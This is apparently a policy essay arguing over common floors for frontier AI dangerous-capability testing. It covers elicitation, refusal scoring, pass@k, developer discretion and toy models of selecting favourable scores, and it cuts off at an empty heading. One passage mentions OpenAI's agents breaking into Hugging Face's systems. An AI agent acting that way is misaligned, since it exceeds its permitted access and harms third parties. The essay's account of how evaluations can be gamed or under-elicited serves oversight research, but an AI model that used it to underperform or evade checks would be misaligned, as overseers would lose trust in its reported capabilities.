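# Common Assessment Standards as a Floor Against Favorable Test Methods in Frontier AI

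## How dangerous capability tests decide what a developer must do

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example by guiding the making of a biological weapon, breaking into well-protected computer systems or automating AI research. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these assessments before release and often during training. Most of them have also published a safety framework, a policy that names certain levels of dangerous capability in advance, called capability thresholds, and commits the company to specific steps once a model reaches one. The company may go ahead as planned until a model reaches a threshold, when it must strengthen security, tighten limits on use, or delay.

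In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. The threats they covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The biology part shows most clearly each step from a threat to a verdict.

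### From a threat to a threshold

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes how companies design these tests. Companies first choose broad areas of risk, then work with specialists on threat scenarios that spell out who might do what and how severe the harm would be. They then base tests on these scenarios. The kind that takes the fewest resources compares a new model with an older one that the company already judged safe. A second kind looks for the particular skill whose absence experts think holds attackers back. The kind that takes the most resources simulates a long stretch of the attack, for instance by having novices attempt a series of laboratory steps, half of the novices with the model and half without, and comparing how far each group gets.

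OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

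Nobody can measure either of these directly, because doing so would mean committing the crime. OpenAI reasons that the novice's main bottleneck is laboratory skill, especially hands-on knowledge of what to do when an experiment goes wrong, so it tests for that instead.

### From tasks to a verdict

A test's task set is the questions or exercises it contains. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI used four task sets, each with a cutoff that it calls an indicative threshold.

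| Task set | OpenAI's line | Where the line comes from | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology troubleshooting questions | 31% | about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on tacit knowledge | 80% | the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
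| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column exists because OpenAI trains its models to decline some biology questions, and a scoring program marks a refusal as a wrong answer. On the tacit-knowledge questions, Astra's raw score corresponds to 38 right answers out of 60, well under the line. OpenAI then counted refusals and evasive answers as successes, which raised the total to 54 and put Astra over the line. Astra passed two of the four tests by raw scores and three by adjusted scores.

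The pass criterion is the rule for deciding from test scores whether a model has reached the threshold. It includes the line for each test, how refusals are counted and how several results combine. SecureBio, the research nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, also tested Astra before release, and it removed refused questions from the count instead of crediting them. Both methods are defensible, but they can give different scores for the same answers. A score also means little without its line. Astra's 48% on unpublished protocols exceeded the line for High in biology, while its 78% on a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments fell short of the line for High in AI self-improvement.

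Astra scored above the threshold on three of four tests, so OpenAI decided to treat it as High in biology. OpenAI called this a precaution that it might reverse after further laboratory studies, and noted that two of the three tests may have become too easy to be very informative. For Critical, it ran four other tests, mostly on predicting how proteins and viruses behave, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. OpenAI wrote that three of those four thresholds were difficult to set. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, with an empirical baseline in one case.

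A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out what the model can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, a larger computing budget or further training. In the Critical biology tests, for example, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual training to refuse. The test method consists of the elicitation, the set of tasks and the pass criterion.

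Much elicitation consists of building a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop, so that it can try something, look at the result and try again. When OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a web browser, they ran it in the harness of Codex, the company's coding product, with debuggers, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. A model answering a single prompt without a harness could not have run the browser.

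Tests that allow repeated attempts need a rule for scoring them. Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same model, succeeding on one attempt in five, therefore has a 20% chance of solving the task under pass@1, 59% under pass@4 and 89% under pass@10. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, reported that the model solved nine of ten long hacking exercises at least once and had an average success rate of 59% across the set. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again, and the second to one who gets a single try.

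### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

When a model writes a working attack, the test shows that it has that ability. When it fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not find a way to elicit it, and the score is the same in both cases. If S(m) is a model's expected score under elicitation method m, the quantity that matters for safety is the highest S(m) over every method that a capable user might try. Testers try only a few methods, so, leaving chance aside, the score they measure is at most that maximum, and they cannot tell how far below it they are. Under-elicitation occurs when the measured score falls short of what a capable user could obtain.

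Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that more thorough testing cannot remove this limit, because no principled method exists for checking whether elicitation was optimal. Their main example is an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, which in a first test exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the memory reserved for it. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts, so treating the first result as a ceiling would have understated the model's ability by a factor of twenty.

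In a milder case from Astra's own tests, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning software with all its usual defenses in place. OpenAI's experts, using different targets and a different set-up, saw Astra break a hardened browser. Astra took 29 hours to break a first build, which turned out to lack some of the production version's defenses, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The two exercises differ in too many ways to tell why their results diverged, but Irregular's result alone would have supported a more reassuring conclusion about Astra's capabilities. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do.

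Low scores can still be useful evidence about misuse by people. As Barnett and Thiergart concede, testers only need to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to versions without safety training. If testers try hard with such advantages, a low score is decent evidence that a weakly resourced attacker would fail too, but after a casual effort it is close to no evidence. The developer usually decides how hard the testers try. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

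High scores also need careful interpretation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI then built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor. A score gives a lower bound on a model's capability only for the tasks tested, and applying that bound to the threat requires a further argument that the tasks resemble the threat closely enough.

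### What crossing a threshold costs

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, and it must meet a security standard while developing the model. A model at the Critical level requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 text also requires the company to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards for that level.

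OpenAI has rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had these capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks. Part of that delay, a two-week pause in some training, instead followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents had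 broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Restricted access was the more lasting consequence. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later through a program named Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the default Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access completed 92%. Ordinary customers therefore pay for a model with that ability almost entirely disabled. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring would sometimes slow or stop their legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to security.

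OpenAI also bears costs. It monitors all external use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing expense, and one part of its automated search for ways around the safeguards took an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. It presumably loses sales too, but it gave no figure for them in either announcement. A developer that expects such costs if its model reaches a threshold has a reason to prefer a test result below it.

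### Who runs the tests and who decides

Developers mostly run the tests and judge the results themselves. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. SecureBio, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested Astra before its release, but OpenAI made the final judgment. UK AISI is a government body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

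In this case the company reached a conclusion about its own product that was expensive for it, which shows that self-assessment can constrain a developer. The evidence was also unusually clear, because a working attack on the current release of a browser is hard to explain away. Even so, OpenAI had to judge whether successes against a browser and an operating system, together with benchmark results, amounted to "many" hardened systems. Such choices matter more near a threshold, where a different treatment of refusals, a few more attempts or a better scaffold can each move a score across the line. The company making these choices also has to pay for whatever the result requires. Developer discretion is this freedom to choose how to assess a model and what to do about the result.

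A regulator or standards body could remove some of this discretion by setting a common floor. It could specify a task set, a number of attempts, a minimum computing budget and a threshold, and require every developer to meet that minimum while leaving each free to do more. It would be harder to specify how a skilled tester recognizes that a model can do better than its results show, or when three results out of four should count as crossing the threshold. Fixing one choice may also cause displacement, where developers use the discretion they still have over another. The open questions are which of these steps a rule can fix and where the discretion moves when it does.

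## The argument for a common floor and the arguments against it

The safety case for a common floor has five premises:

1. Reaching a capability threshold costs a developer time and money.
2. The verdict depends on the test method as well as on the model.
3. The developer picks the method.
4. Outsiders cannot easily see how good the method was.
5. Competition penalizes whoever tests hardest, because that company bears costs its rivals avoid.

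If all five hold, developers will tend to settle on test methods that favor their own models, and a company that tests more rigorously on its own will put itself at a disadvantage. Supporters of a floor conclude that someone with authority over all developers should set a minimum standard.

Some of these premises have better support than others. The delays and restricted access that followed Astra's Critical rating show that reaching a threshold can disadvantage a developer, and GPT-4 Turbo's gains from a better scaffold show how much an assessment's verdict can depend on its method. There is little dispute that developers choose their own methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework and sets out how the company will evaluate its own models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs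 officer, concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

How much outsiders can see depends partly on disclosure. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. A reader with all of this could spot a careless test but still could not tell what results a better scaffold would have produced. Disclosure therefore weakens premise 4 without removing it.

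The premise that rigorous testing puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage has the least direct evidence. OpenAI accepted the negative consequences of its finding on Astra, but nobody has shown what its rivals gained. The premise matters because it is the reason for making the floor common. If there were no such disadvantage, persuasion or a voluntary guideline might be enough.

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that a prescribed minimum would help. The premises explain only why results may be too favorable. For a minimum to help, someone must be able to write one that improves on what developers would do anyway, and developers must not be able to meet it while using their remaining discretion to produce overly favorable results. Several of the objections below are objections to this assumption.

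A test method can favor a developer without any dishonesty on the developer's part. Suppose a model counts as over the threshold if it solves at least half of a set of tasks, and it has a one-in-five chance of solving each task on any given attempt. With three attempts per task, it will solve about 49% of them, and with four, about 59%. A team that budgeted for three attempts would therefore report a result below the threshold.

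Developers have an incentive to stop testing while a model still scores below a capability threshold. Each additional week of elicitation costs money and can change the result only by showing that the model crosses the threshold, so a release date is an easy reason to stop. Once a model has clearly crossed it, further elicitation cannot undo the finding. A tired team and a dishonest one can publish the same score, and a rule about test methods applies to both without anyone having to establish motive.

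### Comparable, accurate and safer

People who favor a floor often run together three claims about what it would do. They need different arguments and different evidence.

One argument for a common floor is that it makes results comparable. If every developer uses the same tasks, number of attempts and computing budget, a difference between two scores mostly reflects the models. Since developers may exceed the floor, this holds only if each also reports its score at the minimum. Otherwise, one company could publish a result from ten attempts and another a result from one, and both would comply. To test comparability, two teams could separately apply the same minimum to the same model and see whether they reach the same verdict.

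A score is accurate to the extent that it comes close to what a capable user could obtain. Comparable scores can still be badly wrong. If a rule had fixed the first scaffold that researchers used with GPT-4 Turbo, every developer would have reported comparable scores, and all of them could have been far too low. A common harness may also suit one company's model better than another's. A floor's effect on accuracy can be assessed by measuring the gap between developers' results and those of an outside team with more time and money, before and after the floor takes effect.

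The claim that a floor makes developers safer also depends on the threshold being sensible, the developer acting on the result, and the safeguards working. A researcher could look for developers whose results crossed a threshold because of the floor, and check whether they then delayed a release or strengthened their safeguards. If the floor produced more accurate results but developers didn't change their conduct, that would count against the claim.

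### Who wants shared standards, and standards of what

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) argues mainly that standards would make evaluations comparable by giving them a common baseline. For testing standards, including safety thresholds, she favors a group of like-minded governments working through their AI safety institutes. She rates such a group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, because most of the world would have no part in it.

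*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) gives two reasons for the institutes to align their evaluation methods. Companies would face fewer conflicting demands, and they would have less to gain by moving to the country with the weakest standards. The second reason implies that governments face competitive pressure as companies do, since a country that tests strictly may lose developers to one that does not.

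Thurnherr also identifies a difficulty in drafting a floor. She thinks the institutes should share general evaluation standards by default, but puts detailed methods, including ways of eliciting dangerous capabilities, in a "gray area" because a leak could help someone misuse a model. A regulator can safely publish a minimum number of attempts, but publishing the best known technique for getting a model to help with a weapon is riskier, even if that technique affects the score far more.

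Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, looks further ahead to an international agency that would harmonize and monitor national regimes. As governments set up these regimes, he expects growing pressure to close loopholes and prevent free-riding. Regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a model can be released, and require more testing or better safeguards where the evidence fell short. This argument is about safety and depends as much on a government's power to hold a model back as on a shared test method.

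*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for changing what companies test. Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, objects that companies define their thresholds loosely. Reasonable people can disagree, for example, about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon in OpenAI's earlier framework. He would replace such wording with a standard list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs to perform the dangerous act at all. Companies would adopt the list by reference, test for those skills, and commit to protective measures if a model has them. They would also write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting.

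Pistillo's list would reduce a developer's freedom to interpret its own thresholds and make compliance easier for outsiders to check. It would standardize what developers test for but not how thoroughly they test. Two companies could test for the same precursory skill, one with a good scaffold and one without, and reach opposite conclusions.

Developers joined the call in 2026, though their requests varied. In an earlier letter to California's governor, OpenAI had asked for harmonization as relief from differing state rules, which uniform rules can provide without being demanding. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. By September, Lehane was asking Congress for mandatory rules, including "common testing and independent-assessment requirements". His statement does not specify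 tasks, elicitation effort or a pass criterion. He adds that harmonization should not freeze requirements in place.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific about enforcement. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model whose risks in those areas were unacceptable. Anthropic's summary of its legislative proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, divides the work somewhat differently. Developers would test their own models and publish a summary, at least one independent evaluator would review the work, and governments and industry would set standards for the evaluators. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, at companies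 with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

California has taken a similar route. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on third-party evaluation and audits, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. Lehane says one sets up a process for designating qualified assessors and the other requires auditors to register and meet independence requirements. These rules govern who checks the developer's work, but without a common method, an independent evaluator still has to decide how much elicitation is enough.

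NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House accuse the companies of seeking rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. Lehane answers that the requirements should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already asked California in August to add to its frontier AI law, SB 53, to raise the bar "across the industry". Self-interest would be consistent with the argument for a floor, since a company that already pays for heavy testing benefits when its rivals must pay too. It is still a reason to watch who drafts the minimum, because a large developer has an interest in proposing one that it already meets.

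### The science of testing is young

A rule written now would lock in today's poor understanding of how to test. When METR (2024) published guidelines for elicitation, it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by its own method. More recently, AiNews reported that Anthropic, looking back on two and a half years of its scaling policy, still found it difficult to tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

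Standards bodies are also slow. Pistillo says an international standard usually takes about three years to develop, and Fort notes that revisions typically come every five years. A floor written at that pace could describe models nobody uses any more. Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's earlier preference for transparency laws, arguing that binding rules written in 2023 or 2024 could have imposed pointless work while missing the main risks. Thurnherr adds that if every institute adopts the same approach, they may all share its mistakes and find the approach hard to change.

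Pistillo replies that experts can start with the parts they agree on. Companies could settle a first version through the Frontier Model Forum and leave formal bodies to improve it later. He cites a small consortium's standard that an international standard later incorporated. Fort observes that a committee may reopen a standard whenever it chooses, so the five-year interval is a custom rather than a legal limit. Amodei himself now thinks the risks are definite enough for binding rules.

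The objection that the science is too young is stronger against fixed tasks and thresholds than against a minimum for elicitation effort. A crude minimum can still be useful. Requiring tools and several attempts rules out the weakest tests, and a developer that knows a better technique can add it. But tasks leak into training data or become too easy, as OpenAI suspected of some of Astra's tests, and thresholds can be set too high or too low, which is a good reason to revise both often.

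This objection is consistent with all five premises but not with the argument's unstated assumption that someone can write a minimum standard worth having. Evaluators could test that assumption by applying a floor written a year or two ago to current models and checking whether the results still match those of a skilled team free to use any method.

### A minimum may become the most anyone does

Some developers now test harder than any law requires, partly because they are unsure how much is enough. A legal minimum would give them an answer. Managers could then ask why the company is paying for more, and staff who want another month of elicitation would lose their best argument. If courts and customers treated compliance as proof of care, the company would have even less reason to exceed the minimum.

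Suppose three developers spend ten, six and two weeks on elicitation, and a regulator sets a minimum of four. If the first two carry on as before, the only change is that the third moves up to four weeks. If all three settle at four weeks, the weakest test improves but the average falls from six weeks to four. If the first developer also has the most capable model, the largest cut falls on the model for which good testing matters most.

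Anthropic (2026) offers a partial remedy in the full text of its legislative proposal, which states that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself give a company immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. A developer that met the minimum but ignored an obvious reason to test further could still face a claim. The strength of this incentive to test further depends on whether anyone could prove that more testing would have found the danger, and outsiders cannot see the quality of a test. A regulator could also raise the minimum as best practice improves, but a company that expects this has some reason not to demonstrate better practice.

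The objection is in tension with premise 5. If hard testing already put companies at a severe competitive disadvantage, they would make little effort above the minimum, and a floor would have little to reduce. OpenAI's long attack on a hardened browser suggests that there is some effort above the minimum. Records of attempts per task, computing budgets and staff time at the stricter companies, before and after a floor comes in, would show how much. If effort fell toward the minimum at companies that had been well above it, and did not fall similarly where no floor applied, that would support the objection.

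### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the approach behind California's law. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government then verifies their claims. The report says that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed. A system that generates evidence first is meant to ease this dilemma.

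The point about expertise is serious. A developer knows what it trained the model to do, has seen earlier versions fail, and can often guess which tool or prompt would help. A regulator that prescribes a method substitutes its own judgment for that of people who know the system better. On this view, the right response to hidden test quality is to give outsiders the access and skill to see it. If outsiders could verify test quality, premise 4 would be false and the developer's choice of method would do less harm.

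But an inspector needs a standard to verify against. An inspector who learns that a company allowed ten attempts and built a modest scaffold must still decide whether that was adequate, and without a common minimum the answer depends on who is judging. The people at the company who have the relevant knowledge also have an interest in a low score. A floor would still let them use all of that knowledge to test beyond the minimum. The paper itself says that California must strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, so the verification this approach depends on is not yet complete.

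Researchers could measure the point in dispute here by giving experienced reviewers reports on strong tests and deliberately weakened ones, with the disclosures that OpenAI recommends, and seeing whether the reviewers can tell which is which. If they mostly can, verification may be enough for that part of the method. If they cannot, disclosure alone will not protect anyone from a weak test.

### Results that bind nobody

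A common floor cannot make anyone safer if developers release their models regardless of test results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this weakness in OpenAI's blueprint. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time. Pistillo cites researchers who doubt that companies would pause even if they could not show that a system was safe.

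Some people don't want the tests to give government a veto over releases. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, approves of having a civilian agency test models, mostly outside classified settings, to keep the testing from becoming a licensing regime. Amodei, by contrast, would let government block a release, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

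This objection disputes premise 1. If nothing follows from crossing a threshold, crossing it does not burden the developer, who then has no reason to test weakly. A floor would then produce better information and little else. The measures OpenAI took over Astra make the objection hard to maintain in full. However, OpenAI chose them under a framework it wrote itself, so the case does not show that a less willing developer would act on its results. A fair test would compare developers' release plans before their assessments with what they did afterwards, and include cases where a high score changed nothing.

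### Making developers defend their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would instead require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. They argue that a low score is reassuring only if evaluators considered all the relevant threats, chose test tasks that are necessary steps toward the real harm, and adequately elicited the model's capabilities. Companies that use tests to forecast the dangers of future models must make seven more assumptions, including that warning signs appear well before the dangerous capability does.

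Under the proposal, a developer would publish its assumptions, as far as it safely could, and justify each of them. Third-party experts would review the justifications. Development would halt if tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer failed to justify an assumption. Barnett and Thiergart would still have companies run tests whose assumptions they cannot justify, but companies would not use those tests to argue that a model is safe.

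This duty makes weak elicitation less useful to a company. Under a floor, a developer that has met the minimum can report a low score and proceed, but here it must first persuade reviewers that it tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities. The duty also covers choices that are difficult to prescribe, such as which threats to consider. It is also relevant to Pistillo's proposal, because a list of precursory capabilities is useful only if those skills must come first, and Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently establish that rigorously.

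The proposed standard of proof is a problem because its effect depends on how strictly reviewers apply it. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless reviewers judged the assumptions very likely to hold, and proponents acknowledge that developers cannot currently justify many of them. Strict reviewers would therefore halt much frontier development, which proponents may consider the right result, while lenient ones would require only a well-written document. Reviewers would hold most of the discretion, so it would matter a great deal who appoints them. Giving several panels the same justifications and counting how often they agree would help show how much the choice of reviewers matters.

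A regulator could combine the two proposals. For misuse by people, a floor could require developers to give testers advantages that attackers lack, and leave each developer to defend its choice of threats and tasks. For harm that a model might cause on its own, evaluators would have to measure something close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to justify a claim that they have done so.

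## What simple models of strategic testing predict

The effect of a common floor depends on what a developer gains by choosing its own test method and on what it does when it can no longer choose. Two small models illustrate these mechanisms. Their numbers are invented and do not estimate how any real company behaves. In the selection model, a developer tries several methods and reports the most favorable score. In the displacement model, a developer may no longer test leniently but can still interpret its results leniently.

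### Picking the lowest of several scores

Suppose a model's true capability is 60 on some scale and the capability threshold is 50. Each defensible test method gives the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 10. A score falls below the threshold when the error lowers it by more than 10 points, which happens with probability 0.16.

If a developer tries k methods and reports the lowest score, that score will be below the threshold unless all k scores exceed it. The probability of reporting a score below the threshold is therefore 1 − 0.841^k, which is 0.58 for five methods and 0.82 for ten. A reader who sees only the reported score can't distinguish it from the result of a single honest test.

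The developer can also decide as it goes, testing once and trying another method only if the score is too high. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) models a researcher who works this way. P-hacking means repeating or varying an analysis until the result is statistically significant. The researcher stops once an estimate is significant, and otherwise continues only while the expected gain from a new estimate exceeds its cost, so the number of tries is finite. In the example above, each new method has a 0.16 chance of getting under the threshold. If exceeding the threshold would cost the developer 100, another try is worthwhile as long as it costs less than about 16. The developer may therefore have little opportunity to select among months-long laboratory studies, but much more among automated benchmarks that run overnight.

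A rule that fixes the test method brings the probability back to 0.16, provided the developer must report its first run. If the developer may repeat the prescribed test and the errors differ between runs, it can again pick the lowest result.

The prescribed method may also be bad. If it scores every model 10 points too low, a model at 60 gets 50 on average and falls below the threshold with probability 0.5. The error affects all developers at once, including those that would have picked a better method and reported whatever it showed. It does the most damage where developers do no more than the standard requires. With these numbers, a fixed method still does better than the lowest of five scores as long as it understates capability by less than 12 points.

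### Moving the threshold instead

The selection model assumes that the threshold stays at 50 whatever developers do. A regulator that knew they were reporting the lowest of five scores could lower the threshold. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, studied this kind of adjustment in general, comparing selected results with the same number of random ones. They found that when errors are normally distributed, selection makes the reported result more informative if the evaluator expects it. One of their examples is the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, in which candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. The examiner knows this and can grade accordingly.

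The reason is that the lowest of five normal scores varies less than a single score. In the example, its standard deviation is 6.7 instead of 10. It is also 11.6 points too low on average, but a regulator that knows this bias can correct for it. Suppose there are also harmless models with a true capability of 40. With one method and a threshold of 50, the regulator misses 16% of the dangerous models, which have a true capability of 60, and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. If developers report the lowest of five scores and the regulator moves the threshold to 35, it still flags 16% of the harmless models but misses only 3% of the dangerous ones.

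The regulator does not have to observe the number of tries. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if errors are normal and extra tries are cheap enough, an evaluator who pays for each result it examines does better with one selected result than with any number of unselected ones. The other side then bears the cost of producing more evidence. This result depends on the evaluator correctly inferring how much selection has taken place. In an earlier draft with the same title, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) note that uncertainty about the number of tries tends to harm the evaluator.

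It can harm honest developers too. With the threshold at 35, a harmless model whose developer tested it only once has a 69% chance of scoring above the threshold. Its developer would have to run more tests in search of a low score just to be treated the same as others.

Statisticians have worked on the same problem. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) notes that the usual significance cutoffs assume no p-hacking, and that earlier corrections ignore how researchers would change their behavior in response. The paper derives cutoffs that produce the intended rate of false positives after researchers have adapted to them. In a related model by McClellan (2022), summarized in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), an approver keeps the researcher experimenting by changing the approval threshold as evidence comes in.

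A regulator could in principle let developers choose the test method and adjust the threshold instead. This looks hard for dangerous capabilities, because thresholds are often stated in words and nobody has a good estimate of how scores vary across the methods developers might use.

There is also a problem with the shape of the errors, because capability tests mostly err on the low side. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build this asymmetry into a model of capability testing. They place danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate, so it can never exceed the truth. If the true level is Y, the probability that the estimate is at most y is

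exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y,

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. When the sensitivity is the same at every level, the shortfall follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/r. Most shortfalls are then small, but a few are very large.

Exponential errors are the standard case in which Di Tillio and colleagues find that selection hurts the evaluator, even when the evaluator expects it. Their sender picks the highest result when errors run upward, which mirrors a developer picking the lowest score when errors run downward. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the average shortfall is 10 points. If the regulator always sets the threshold so that it flags 16% of harmless models, it misses 11% of the models at 60 when developers run one set of tests and 19% when they report the lowest of five independent sets. Moving the threshold no longer makes up for the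 selection.

Better tests help much more. With a single set of tests and the false-alarm rate held at 16%, doubling the sensitivity cuts the miss rate from 11% to under 2%. If errors in capability tests are mostly underestimates, a floor that requires stronger elicitation has an advantage over one that only requires every developer to use the same method.

### When a rule limits only one kind of leniency

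In the displacement model, an honest assessment would put a model 8 points over the threshold. The developer can close this gap through lenient testing, x, such as short elicitation or few attempts. It can also use lenient interpretation, y, perhaps by arguing that the tasks it solved do not resemble the real threat. The two must add up to 8 points, and the cost is

x²/2 + 3y²/2.

The cost term covers staff time, damage to the company's reputation and the risk of discovery. Because of the squares, each further point adds more to it than the one before. Interpretation has the higher cost here, which would make sense if outsiders can spot a weak argument more easily than a weak scaffold.

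Without a rule, the developer divides its leniency between testing and interpretation so that one more point would be equally hard to gain from either. This gives x = 3y, with x = 6 points from testing and y = 2 points from interpretation. A rule then limits x.

| Limit on lenient testing | Testing (x) | Interpretation (y) | Cost of staying below | If crossing costs 50 | If crossing costs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
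| None | 6 | 2 | 24 | Stays below | Stays below |
| At most 4 points | 4 | 4 | 32 | Stays below | Stays below |
| No leniency | 0 | 8 | 96 | Accepts crossing | Stays below |

If crossing costs 50, the partial limit makes evasion slightly more expensive but does not change the verdict. The developer stops evading only once the limit falls to about 2.4 points. A regulator that tightened its test method gradually might therefore see no change in published verdicts at first and wrongly conclude that the method does not matter. If crossing costs 120, even a complete ban on lenient testing only shifts the leniency to how the results are interpreted.

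The complete ban still makes a difference for other models. Closing a gap of g points costs 3g²/8 when the developer has a free choice and 3g²/2 when it can use interpretation alone. With a crossing cost of 50, the developer would close gaps of up to 11.5 points without the ban and 5.8 points with it. With a crossing cost of 120, the limits are 17.9 and 8.9. In both cases the ban halves the largest gap worth closing. A developer's open report of a clear crossing is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a model just over the line, since the gap may have been too large to be worth closing.

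Scrutiny of interpretation works much better when the test method is fixed. Suppose outside reviewers raise the coefficient on y from 3 to 4. Without a limit on testing, the developer shifts a little further toward lenient testing, and the developer's cost rises only from 24 to 25.6. With lenient testing banned, that cost rises from 96 to 128, so the developer would accept crossing even if crossing cost 120.

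### Effort that nobody measures

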